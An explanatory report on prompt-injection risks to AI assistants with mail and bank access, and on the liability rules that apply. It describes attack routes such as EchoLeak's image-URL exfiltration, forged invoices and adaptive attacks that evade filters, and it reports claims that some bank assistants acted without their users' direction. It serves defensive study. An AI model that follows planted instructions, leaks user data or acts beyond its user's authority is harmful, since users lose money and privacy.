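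## Instructions hidden in content the assistant reads

An assistant can disclose private facts through carelessness or because an outsider manipulates it. Anyone who can email the user, comment on a shared document or publish a web page that the assistant visits can put text in front of the model. If the text contains instructions, the model may follow them using the access its user granted. This attack is called prompt injection. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also depends on mixing trusted and untrusted text. The user is usually the victim of prompt injection, whereas in jailbreaking the user tries to persuade the model to break its own rules.

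### One stream of text

Ordinary software keeps code and data apart. A mail program displays the text of a message and never runs it. A language model has no such separation, because the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the text of every email reach it as one sequence. The product can mark where an email begins and ends, but the marks are only more text in the sequence. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies this lack of an enforced boundary as the root cause of such attacks. Vendors train models to ignore instructions from strangers, which makes attacks less likely to work but can't prevent them all.

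Banning assistants from following any instructions in content isn't practical either, because some requests depend on them, like the emailed to-do list in the Progent example. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the tasks in AgentDojo, Progent's main test, by how much the user left open. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the content decided what the assistant should do, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request. Paying the plumber's invoice falls in the middle, since the user names the action but the email supplies the amount and the account number.

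Attackers can also plant false data instead of instructions. Choi and colleagues tested both, including false data that a model mistakes for reliable information, such as a false record of who wrote a comment. The assistant continues with the user's task but relies on the attacker's false information. Against the best defences in their tests, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and false data up to 50% of the time. The team demonstrated such false-data attacks on Claude in Chrome, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and both vendors acknowledged the reports. The forged plumber's invoice is a simpler case of the same problem.

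### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three abilities that lets an attacker steal data through an assistant:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

A mailbox gives an assistant access to both the user's private messages and text written by strangers. The assistant's ways of sending information out are easier to overlook. Email is the obvious route, but any web request can carry data in the address it asks for. Information may therefore reach whoever runs a site when the assistant opens a page, when an app loads an image in the assistant's reply, or when the user clicks a link.

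The three abilities can come from different connectors. A user might add a mail connector and later a web tool, each harmless on its own, and no vendor may have reviewed the two together. Willison argues that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding the combination of all three abilities. This would rule out many of the tasks for which people connect an assistant to their mail.

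### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta is about stolen data, so it doesn't quite fit an assistant that pays a swindler without revealing any secrets. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea to cover other harmful actions. Within one session, an assistant working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
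- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the actions, or the product must have another reliable way to validate them. The two tests give different results for common set-ups:

| Set-up | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Mail only, without sending | Incomplete, unless the app itself can carry data out | A and B; may run unsupervised on the same condition |
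| Mail, with web browsing | Complete, because a web request can carry data | A, B and C; needs supervision |
| Mail, with payments | Data can leave only by a narrow route, such as a payment reference | A, B and C; needs supervision |

If the assistant can also send mail, the first set-up has all three properties too. Meta uses such a mail assistant as its main example and describes three ways to make it safer. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The equivalent of the last option for payments is a parameter constraint that limits the assistant to payees the user has already approved. Planted text could still make the assistant overpay an approved payee, but could not make it pay anyone else.

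The rule's main advantage over a long security review is that it is easy to apply. Its weak point is supervision, because Meta says a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and approval fatigue makes that more likely. Meta also says the rule doesn't address an assistant's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that an assistant with only two properties could still give its user false information from a planted text.

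### EchoLeak and other cases

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why the mail-only set-up needs its condition. Copilot could read the emails and files that an employee could open, but it couldn't send mail by itself. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker could still get data out by sending the employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put confidential details into a web address in its reply. The employee's app automatically contacted that address to load an image, sending the details with the request. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything.

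Microsoft had three relevant protections: a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links from replies, and a list limiting which sites the app could contact. The attack exploited a gap in each. Copilot had no check on where text came from, so a stranger's email could influence what it did with the company's files. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from internal content and basing access on the source of the text.

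Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published the details on 11 June. Later changes reportedly removed some links and images from incoming content and let companies restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US vulnerability database. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

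Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in real use. That seems too strong, because Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found similar flaws, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. EchoLeak was unusual mainly because it required no click.

A related flaw affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. A crafted email could make it search the inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address that carried the data to the attacker. The table's second row describes this set-up. The web request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

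Link previews in chat services can also leak data. To produce a preview, the service fetches the linked page, so any data in the address may reach the page's owner before anyone clicks. A vendor can prevent this by switching off previews for links that an assistant writes. Willison's list of flaws includes one in Slack from August 2024. He says vendors fixed almost all the listed flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Such a fix protects the data from that attack, but the model remains just as likely to follow the next planted instruction.

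### Defences that do not depend on noticing the attack

Many products try to detect planted instructions. Claude's auto mode, for example, scans tool results for them and warns the model when it finds something suspicious. Willison is sceptical of products that advertise a 95% detection rate, because he considers that a failing grade in web security. Other defences limit what planted text can affect when it goes undetected.

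Google DeepMind's CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request, but no emails or web pages, and writes a short program for the task (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can only return information such as a name or an amount. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. It checks those records against fixed rules before each tool call.

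FIDES, which a team at Microsoft developed, relies on labels throughout. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data one label for trust and another for confidentiality. If the assistant combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it:

*readers of the result = readers of the first piece ∩ readers of the second piece*

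If Anna and Ben may read one letter, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. FIDES applies two main rules. An action with real consequences, such as a payment, may run only if trusted information led to it. Data may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

A strict version of these rules would stop the assistant from doing anything important after it had read one untrusted email. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a named variable, so the planning model sees only the name. If the planning model needs information from the text, a separate model reads it and answers in a restricted form. For example, the answer to "does this email ask for a meeting?" can be only yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room for instructions, though the attacker can still cause a wrong answer.

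*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a blunter approach called SEAgent. It applies mandatory access control, in which a central set of rules determines what is allowed and the assistant cannot waive them. The researchers label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or changes data, how sensitive it is, whether its results are trustworthy and whether they are personal. SEAgent also keeps a map of how information has moved during the task. One of its rules forbids any write action of moderate or high sensitivity after the assistant has taken in unfiltered outside content.

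SEAgent also has to handle planted instructions that take effect later. A web page might tell the assistant to do something at the user's next request, and a system that tracked only the current request would by then have lost the link between the instruction and the page. SEAgent clears the conversation after each request and restores only the parts the next one needs, along with the record of where they came from. The Rule of Two has a similar problem if an assistant's memory carries text from one session into another.

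### The plumber's payment, with the source of each value

The user again asks the assistant to pay the plumber's invoice in their mail. With a design like CaMeL's, the request would go through these steps:

1. The planning model receives the request and the list of tools. It writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and pays.
2. Software runs the program and fetches the email. The reading model returns £240 and an account number. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no forwarding step and the reading model can't add one.
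3. The software labels both values as coming from an untrusted email.
4. The payment call reaches the policy check. An example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. The software therefore refuses the call.
5. The product can ask the user for the missing information. If the user chooses the plumber from their saved payees and enters £240, both values come from a trusted source and the payment can run.

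The second step alone would not stop a forged invoice, because the program would be what the user wanted and only the account number would be wrong. Ji, Wu and colleagues showed the same weakness when they tested CaMeL on a simulated smart home. The owner asked the assistant to let in their daughter, whose ID was in a message, but planted text replaced her ID with the attacker's. The assistant followed the correct plan and opened the door to the wrong person. Stopping this requires a rule about where the ID came from.

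Such a rule blocks payment of both real and forged invoices because it can't distinguish them. It leaves the decision to the user, who may know that the plumber has changed banks or may copy the number from the forged email without checking. SEAgent's rule would presumably block the payment even if the user had typed the account number, because the assistant had read outside mail before trying to pay.

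### How much work the assistant can still do

The systems' developers and one independent team have tested them on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In the table, "without" means an ordinary assistant in the FIDES and SEAgent tests, and CaMeL's two-model design with its policy checks switched off in the CaMeL tests.

| System and model | Successful attacks without → with | Tasks completed without → with |
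|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 48 → 0 | 98.8% → 52.5% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 → 0 of 231 | 66.7% → 37.5% |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 → 0 of 357 | 70.8% → 37.5% |
| SEAgent | 51.4% → 0% | Measured on other tasks |

The CaMeL figures come from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which reran CaMeL with newer models. They cover only completed runs, since some runs under attack did not finish. The task figures are imprecise because they come from 16 tasks, each tried three times. Even so, the policy checks prevented only a handful of attacks and nearly halved the number of completed tasks. In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a step that the user's task would never include, so planning before reading was generally enough to stop it.

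The remaining combinations matter more for payments because the program already contains the step the attacker needs. A bank might reasonably accept many refused tasks to stop the last few attacks, but a user who has to finish most of the work by hand would probably turn the protection off.

Costa and colleagues' result of zero also depends on how they labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, which makes the benchmark a clear test of the rules but gives FIDES information that a real product wouldn't have. A developer who wrongly trusted the subject line of an email would leave a gap in the defence. Across AgentDojo's four settings, 152 attacks genuinely succeeded against an ordinary assistant, and 21 against FIDES without its policy checks.

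SEAgent's security and usefulness figures come from different tests. On API-Bank, a set of simpler tool tasks, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% with SEAgent. This small loss is weak evidence about payments, because SEAgent's main rule forbids tasks like reading a bill and then paying it. In another run on API-Bank, SEAgent stopped an assistant from recording health data or making an appointment after the assistant had looked something up on Wikipedia.

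Researchers disagree about whether better models will eliminate the loss of usefulness these defences cause. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's loss comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models improve at planning and writing code. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of five models. Part of the loss comes from weak models. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, largely because o1 made fewer errors with the variables. But a better planner can't complete a task that the rules forbid. If the user says "pay the bill in this file" and the rule rejects account numbers from files, even the most capable model will have to stop and ask.

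Garby and colleagues' own system, Randori, allows an exception. The planning model may declare that it will accept a particular untrusted value, but only before it sees any outside text. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs under attack. In both, the user had asked the assistant to make a payment as instructed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers had met the same case and treated it as outside what their system was meant to prevent. Rules about data flow can't resolve it, because the user asked the assistant to follow the file.

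### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic relies more on models that resist planted instructions and on its automated check. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, an outside company paid by Anthropic, tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run 10 times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand.

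| Models | With automated review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Without auto mode, only about 2 of 2,160 attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded, an average of 0.09% over three models. With auto mode, none did, as Anthropic emphasises. The test therefore provides strong evidence about the models' own resistance to attack but very little about auto mode's check. Automated review made a larger measurable difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing successful attacks from about 137 to 42 in 720 attempts.

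The comparison between vendors needs some caution. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of its review mode shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attackers had refined their texts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against any of the tested models.

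Some risk may also remain even when no attack succeeds in a test. If all 720 runs were independent, each Claude model's result would be consistent, by the usual 95% standard, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Ten runs of the same scenario are probably not independent, because a text that fails once is likely to fail again. Counting each set of ten as one observation raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, and even a much lower rate would matter to a criminal who can send a million emails.

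### When the attacker can adapt

Real attackers can change their text after it fails, and Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to imitate this. It starts with known attacks and tries them on a protected assistant, observing only which ones succeed. A language model then generates possible reasons why the others failed and writes a new version. After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the best attack.

PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions, stopped every attack in the fixed set when it protected GPT-4o-mini, but AutoDojo's attacks got past it 28.0% of the time. For another filter, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. The filters had apparently learned to recognise the wording of familiar attacks. They were weakest when the user asked the assistant to follow instructions in the content, since an attack could then look like an ordinary item on a to-do list. Rewording should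 not help against CaMeL's rules if the developer has written them correctly, because they check where a value came from, not how the text is phrased.

Ma and colleagues also found that a resistant model can make any defence look good. The fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so the success rate was close to zero with every defence they added. The same problem affects the Trajectory Labs result for auto mode.

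AutoDojo's main results come from smaller and older models than those in the Trajectory Labs test, so its 28.0% is not an estimate for Claude Opus 5. A closer comparison would let an attacker make repeated attempts against Opus 5 with auto mode on, and would include false data as well as planted instructions. Stronger attackers than AutoDojo are also possible. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences, but those attackers had full knowledge of the defence, access to the model's internal values and a lot of computing power. A fraudster who emails invoices to a commercial assistant has none of those advantages, but can see which invoices are paid.

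## Bank accounts: reading balances and moving money

The finance features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can read bank accounts but can't pay anyone, so a forged invoice does no damage unless someone else pays it. The dispute between banks and AI companies in late 2026 was mostly about assistants that log in to the bank's website with the customer's password and can then do nearly everything the customer can.

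| | Data-sharing service, such as Plaid | Connection offered by the bank | Customer's password |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | Read balances and transactions | Use the tools the bank provides, which may include preparing payments | Almost anything the customer can do online |
| What the bank can see | Usually, requests from the service | Which product is connected and which tools it calls | What looks like the customer logging in |
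| How access ends | The user disconnects the account | The user removes the connector, the login expires or the bank withdraws it | The user changes the password or the bank blocks the login |

### Read-only feeds

ChatGPT's finance feature depends on Plaid, a company that passes data from more than 12,000 financial institutions to apps the customer chooses. The user picks a bank, signs in through Plaid and selects accounts, and ChatGPT copies the data and keeps it up to date. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT receives balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. It can't move money, pay bills, change account settings, or open or close accounts. OpenAI first offered the feature to Pro subscribers in the US and has since extended it to free users there.

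Anthropic (2026) announced a similar beta feature, Personal Finance, on 5 November. It also uses Plaid and is open only to paying subscribers in the US. Claude receives the last four digits of each account number, balances, credit limits and up to 24 months of transactions, according to Mint's *Anthropic brings bank account connectivity to Claude* (2026). Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too* points out that Anthropic doesn't train its models on conversations in the finance section, whereas OpenAI applies the user's general setting, which allows training by default.

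A read-only feed gives strong protection against theft, because the assistant has no payment tool that a hidden instruction could make it use, but the user can still get bad advice. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* warns that spending totals can be wrong if they include transfers, credit card payments or duplicates of pending transactions, and some banks share balances without due dates. A user who asks how much cash they can move into savings might get too high a figure, make the transfer themselves and miss a rent payment.

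When a user disconnects the accounts, OpenAI removes the copied data from its systems and Plaid deletes the data tied to that connection, both within 30 days. Past conversations and "financial memories", such as a note that the user owes their parents money, remain until the user deletes them separately.

Data can also pass through more than one company before it reaches an assistant. Monarch, a budgeting app, lets outside AI tools read its users' financial data or edit it, for example by changing a transaction's tag. Monarch's *Connect Your AI Tools to Your Finances* explains that when a tool reads data from Plaid, Monarch has to give Plaid the tool's name, the time and a user ID. So Plaid learns which assistant is reading the data, but the bank may not.

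Meta's Muse, a personal assistant released in autumn 2026, fits more than one column of the table. It can analyse spending through a service like Plaid, according to Mother Jones, but some customers also give it their bank passwords so that it can act for them. Mother Jones treats both as breaches of most banks' rules, but JPMorgan and Citi allow read-only access through approved providers and object to the password logins.

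### Connections that the bank offers

First Internet Bank, an American online bank, has its own connector for Claude. The bank says customers must sign in on its page, review the permissions and authorise access every seven days. A forgotten connection therefore lapses within a week, whereas a Google refresh token can last as long as the assistant keeps using it. The bank also tells customers to choose "Allow always" when Claude asks for access, so the weekly login may be the only regular check. Found, a banking app for small businesses, offers a read-only connector, and customers must use Found's own app to pay anyone.

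Mercury provides business accounts through partner banks. The tools on Anthropic's *Mercury* page include "requestSendMoney" and "requestTransferMoney", which set up a payment or transfer for someone to approve in Mercury. Other tools list the requests awaiting approval, but none can approve them. A planted instruction might get Claude to request a payment, but a person would still have to release it on a screen that Mercury controls. By contrast, Griffin's "create-and-submit-payment" tool creates a payment and submits it in one step.

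Mercury's connector can also look up saved recipients, but the page lists no tool for adding one. If "requestSendMoney" accepts only saved recipients, which seems likely, the assistant couldn't request a payment to an account number from a forged invoice until someone at the company added it by hand. That restriction wouldn't prevent a request for the wrong amount, though, and a bookkeeper who approves forty requests every Friday might not notice the error.

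### Why a bank can't recognise an assistant with a password

An assistant logs in to a bank account with the customer's username and password. If the bank also asks for a one-time code, the customer supplies it or the assistant finds it in the customer's email. The bank's systems then treat every request as the customer's. *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the assistant has the same permissions as the customer, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did.

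The bank can still look for clues, such as the internet address a login comes from. In the late 2010s a large American lender asked Cushion, a start-up whose chatbot logged in to customers' accounts to dispute fees, for the addresses of its computers. The lender later warned that it might block the company. Cushion's founder replied that firms like his would have "no problem bypassing any blocking attempts", according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert*. An assistant that runs on its vendor's servers may be just as easy to spot. One that operates the browser on the customer's laptop shares the customer's address and device, so the bank has little except its typing and clicking to identify it by.

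Even if a bank can recognise an assistant, it also needs to know whether the customer asked for a particular transfer, and it never sees the conversation containing that request. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would tell companies when an assistant is acting for a customer. This could help banks recognise legitimate assistants, but a criminal could send the same signal unless the bank could verify it. The signal would also make assistants easier to block, so vendors may hesitate to use it before banks agree to allow assistants access.

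Banks already offer people a better arrangement than sharing a password. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) lets a customer appoint a delegate, who can either only view an account or also make transactions. Each delegate has their own username and password. If a mother appoints her daughter, the bank knows which of them made a payment and can remove the daughter without locking the mother out. An assistant that uses the mother's password can't be restricted, identified or removed in this way.

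### The user's permission and the bank's permission

When a customer gives an assistant their password, the assistant has the customer's permission to enter the account but not the bank's. It needs both, because the bank's terms can forbid customers from sharing access. Citi (2026), for example, requires customers to agree not to give their password to any other person, and reserves the right to cut off any outside assistant without notice.

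Once a customer gives an assistant their password, Citi's terms also treat everything the assistant does as authorised by the customer, even if it contradicts their instructions. This applies even if the customer only wanted it to review their spending. Plaid's feed and Mercury's connector avoid much of this problem because they give assistants narrower access.

American law doesn't yet settle when a bank must permit access to a customer's account data. In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that would have required banks to share this data free of charge with third parties their customers authorised. Banks sued, a court stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule, and the first deadline passed in April 2026 without effect. In August the CFPB sent a new proposal for government review. The open questions include whether banks may charge for access and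 who counts as a customer's representative. Until the CFPB settles them, even read-only access depends largely on what each bank agrees to.

### The October 2026 dispute

Several banks announced restrictions before the story that made the dispute famous. On 13 October, Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told analysts that the bank wouldn't let just any outside assistant into its systems. The next day, Rick Wurster of the brokerage Charles Schwab said his firm was blocking "unauthorized agents who try to log in on behalf of clients" (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*).

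In *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 22 October that major banks had detected unauthorised assistants in customers' accounts. Her unnamed sources, bank executives and others familiar with the matter, said customers had generally given the assistants permission and a password, in breach of the banks' rules. They also said some assistants had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

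The claim that assistants acted without users' direction is the more alarming one, but the evidence for it is thin. Reuters had its own sources for the blocking, but this claim came only from Axios, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Mills's sources also said that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an assistant's activity, so it is unclear how those banks identified undirected actions unless customers told them afterwards. Mills's example in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* was an assistant that phoned a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed any "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

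Nobody has established any losses. The Axios report included no count of affected accounts and no confirmed thefts, and Mills told CBS News that the assistants were not hacking accounts or draining them.

David Sacks, an investor whom CBS News calls the White House's AI czar, replied that most of the activity looked like customers sharing their passwords with assistants. This might break the banks' terms, he wrote, but such cases were "in no way cyberattacks". Mills's own account largely agrees. But Sacks's distinction between authorised and rogue assistants leaves out the case that matters most for liability, in which a customer gives an assistant access and it then does something they never wanted. Sacks did call full write access with a customer's password "a different risk category". According to The Blaze (2026), he described read-only access as a sensible interim step and praised American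 Express for an authorised connection with Muse that users can limit and revoke.

The banks' policies differ more than the headlines suggested. The table uses information from National Law Review and Mills, with later details from PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

| Institution | Rule for outside assistants | What remains possible |
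|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | May not log in with a customer's password | Read-only data through providers such as Plaid |
| Citi | May not log in or make transactions | Limited read-only data through some providers |
| Bank of America | May not move customers' money | Reading balances through authorised connectors |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocked from its platforms, according to Axios's sources | Not reported |
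| Charles Schwab | Blocked if unauthorised | A planned connection for balances and research |
| Wells Fargo | No general block, but the bank may restrict access | Use at the customer's own risk |
| PNC | From December, no transactions without the bank's permission | Whatever the bank specifically permits |

Schwab's planned connection would use MCP. The read-only limit would come from the tools Schwab chooses to provide, because MCP itself doesn't impose one.

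Wurster put the number of blocked attempts by major assistants in the "tens and twenties" each week, which is tiny for a firm with $13.3 trillion in client assets. But that number includes only the attempts Schwab detected, so it would leave out the assistants that are hardest to detect.

### What banks gain by keeping assistants out

Banks have a commercial reason to block assistants as well as a security one. They use deposits to fund loans, and many customers leave money in checking accounts that pay almost nothing. According to Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, American checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while customers could earn 3.3–5% elsewhere. A customer with $10,000 would earn $10 a year at 0.1% and $400 at 4%. An assistant could check rates every morning and move the money, and Sløk warned that many assistants doing so could cause an "agentic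 bank run". National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year, but doesn't explain the calculation.

Charlie Scharf, Wells Fargo's chief executive, called the fear "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online quickly. But many people don't bother, and an assistant would do it for them.

Some of the banks' other decisions fit the commercial explanation. JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, its own tool for moving idle cash, and Schwab has an assistant called Charley. Citi's warning about assistants doesn't apply to tools Citi provides. Access to data is also worth money. In 2025 JPMorgan planned to charge the companies that collect data for apps, which could have cost Plaid up to $300 million a year, according to a JPMorgan memo seen by CNBC. The bank complained that only 13% of the 1.89 billion requests it received that June came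 directly from customers' activity.

On the other hand, the banks still allow the read-only feeds that let ChatGPT advise customers to move idle cash into a better account. Passwords are also a real security problem, since they give an assistant far more access than most tasks require. Security and the wish to keep deposits probably both played a part. How banks treat transfers between a customer's own accounts at different banks could help separate the two motives. These transfers carry less risk of fraud than payments to strangers, but they move deposits to competitors. A bank that let assistants pay bills but not move savings would struggle to justify the restriction on security grounds.

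### Who pays for a mistaken transfer in the US

Regulation E, the main US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers. The limit is $50 if the customer reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft. These limits don't apply to transfers that count as authorised.

Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, define an unauthorised transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. But if the consumer gave someone the "access device", such as a card or PIN, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. Under Wells Fargo's agreement, a username and password also count as an access device.

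Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, an account holder is liable when a relative or co-worker they gave access to exceeds the authority they were given. If a father gives his son a debit card to withdraw $50 and the son withdraws $500, the father bears the whole loss. If the same reasoning covers software, a customer who gives an assistant their password and asks it to pay a $240 bill would bear the loss if it paid $2,400.

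| What happens | Regulation E, on its most likely reading | Citi's terms |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays $2,400 instead of $240 | Customer bears the loss | Customer bears the loss |
| The customer tells the assistant, but not the bank, that it may no longer pay, and it pays anyway | Customer bears the loss | Customer bears the loss |
| A thief steals the password from the assistant's vendor and empties the account | Bank bears most of the loss if the customer reports it promptly | Customer bears the loss |
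| The assistant pays a forged invoice | Customer bears the loss | Customer bears the loss |

Citi's terms differ from the regulation most clearly on stolen passwords. If a password that the customer gave to an assistant leaks, Citi will treat the actions of anyone who uses it as authorised. But the regulation's exception for people to whom the customer gave an access device shouldn't apply, because the customer never gave the thief anything. The federal law behind Regulation E also bars agreements in which consumers waive their rights under it. Citi's sentence on leaked passwords lacks the exception for applicable law that appears in its clause on an assistant's errors. A court would probably apply the regulation anyway, but a customer who reads only the agreement might never make a claim.

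The payment on the forged invoice is harder for the customer to contest, because the assistant had authority to pay and the bank followed its instructions. Under Citi's terms, when a transfer gives both a name and an account number, the receiving bank may rely on the number alone, so the payment may be final even if the account belongs to someone other than the plumber.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer, a change that took effect on 24 November. This mostly extends the May agreement, which already made customers responsible for transactions that a human delegate carried out by mistake. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report, explains that customers must withdraw the assistant's authority in time, keep evidence that they did so and show it if the bank asks.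 They remain responsible until the bank has been told. The requirement for evidence is new. Regulation E's exception requires only that the customer notify the bank, so a bank might have a weak case if it rejected a claim just because the customer lacked evidence.

JPMorgan has a similar clause in an agreement that takes effect in January 2027. On the 13 October call, Dimon warned that customers should understand the "liability transfer" involved in giving an outside assistant access to an account.

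### What the law has not settled

According to the text at Lexaris, Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer depends on who initiated it, and a "person" can only be a human being or an organisation, which excludes an assistant. A bank could make two arguments, either of which would leave the customer with the loss. It could argue that the customer made the transfer and used the assistant as a tool, like a browser, or that the vendor, which is an organisation, made the transfer with a password the customer had provided.

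The customer's argument may be strongest when the assistant works in a browser that is already logged in. Because the vendor never receives the password, the customer could claim that nobody had an access device and nobody had authority for the extra $2,160. Similarly, if an instruction planted by prompt injection makes the assistant pay a thief, the customer could say that the thief initiated the transfer, while the bank could say that the customer's own software did.

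Regulation E does not settle whether the assistant's vendor should repay the customer. Bank of America is working on rules for dividing liability with AI companies, and its chief executive wants a human to authorise any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Business customers, including Mercury's, have less protection because Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts.

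### Customer authentication in Europe

The EU's second Payment Services Directive normally requires banks to check two separate things before an online payment, such as a password and the customer's phone. The directive's technical standards, which have applied since 2019, also tie the approval to a specific amount and payee, so it becomes invalid if either changes. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU.

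Suppose an assistant has the customer's password and prepares a payment of £2,400 to a plumber who is owed £240. The bank's app then shows the plumber's name and the amount on the customer's phone and asks for a fingerprint. The assistant product can't reword or switch off this approval prompt. The customer has a real chance of noticing the extra zero, but probably won't notice a forged account number. Banks may skip the second check for some small payments and for payees the customer has marked as trusted, so a payment based on a misread bill from a familiar plumber could still go through.

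The law also provides for licensed companies that start payments with the customer's consent. If such a payment is unauthorised, the customer's bank normally refunds it first and can then recover the money from the company at fault. This system accommodates assistants that work through one of these companies, but not assistants that log in with the customer's password. Customers who are grossly negligent with their credentials can lose all protection, and it is unclear whether giving them to a well-known assistant would count as gross negligence.

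Since October 2024, British banks have also had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a payment. The rule is meant for cases where the fraudster deceives the customer, but a forged invoice may deceive only the assistant, with the customer approving the payment because the assistant prepared it.

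## Purchases: proving what the user allowed

When someone disputes an online card payment, the shop and the bank can usually point out that a person clicked "buy" on the shop's own page. When an assistant places the order, that evidence is missing. The shop receives an order and payment details, but can't tell whether the user wanted the item, the assistant misread the request, or a planted instruction caused the purchase.

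Card payments have no standard way to convey what a consumer authorised an assistant to do. Shops, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange this information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has drafted a framework for sharing it. Shops can't rely on the framework yet. It is a basis for possible specifications and is open for comment until 30 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*.

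The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a more detailed attempt. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, and extended it to cover purchases that an assistant completes while the user is away.

### The five roles in AP2

AP2 is built around the mandate, a signed record of what a user has allowed an assistant to buy and pay. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles:

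- The **shopping agent** is the assistant. It finds products, fills the basket and drafts the mandates.
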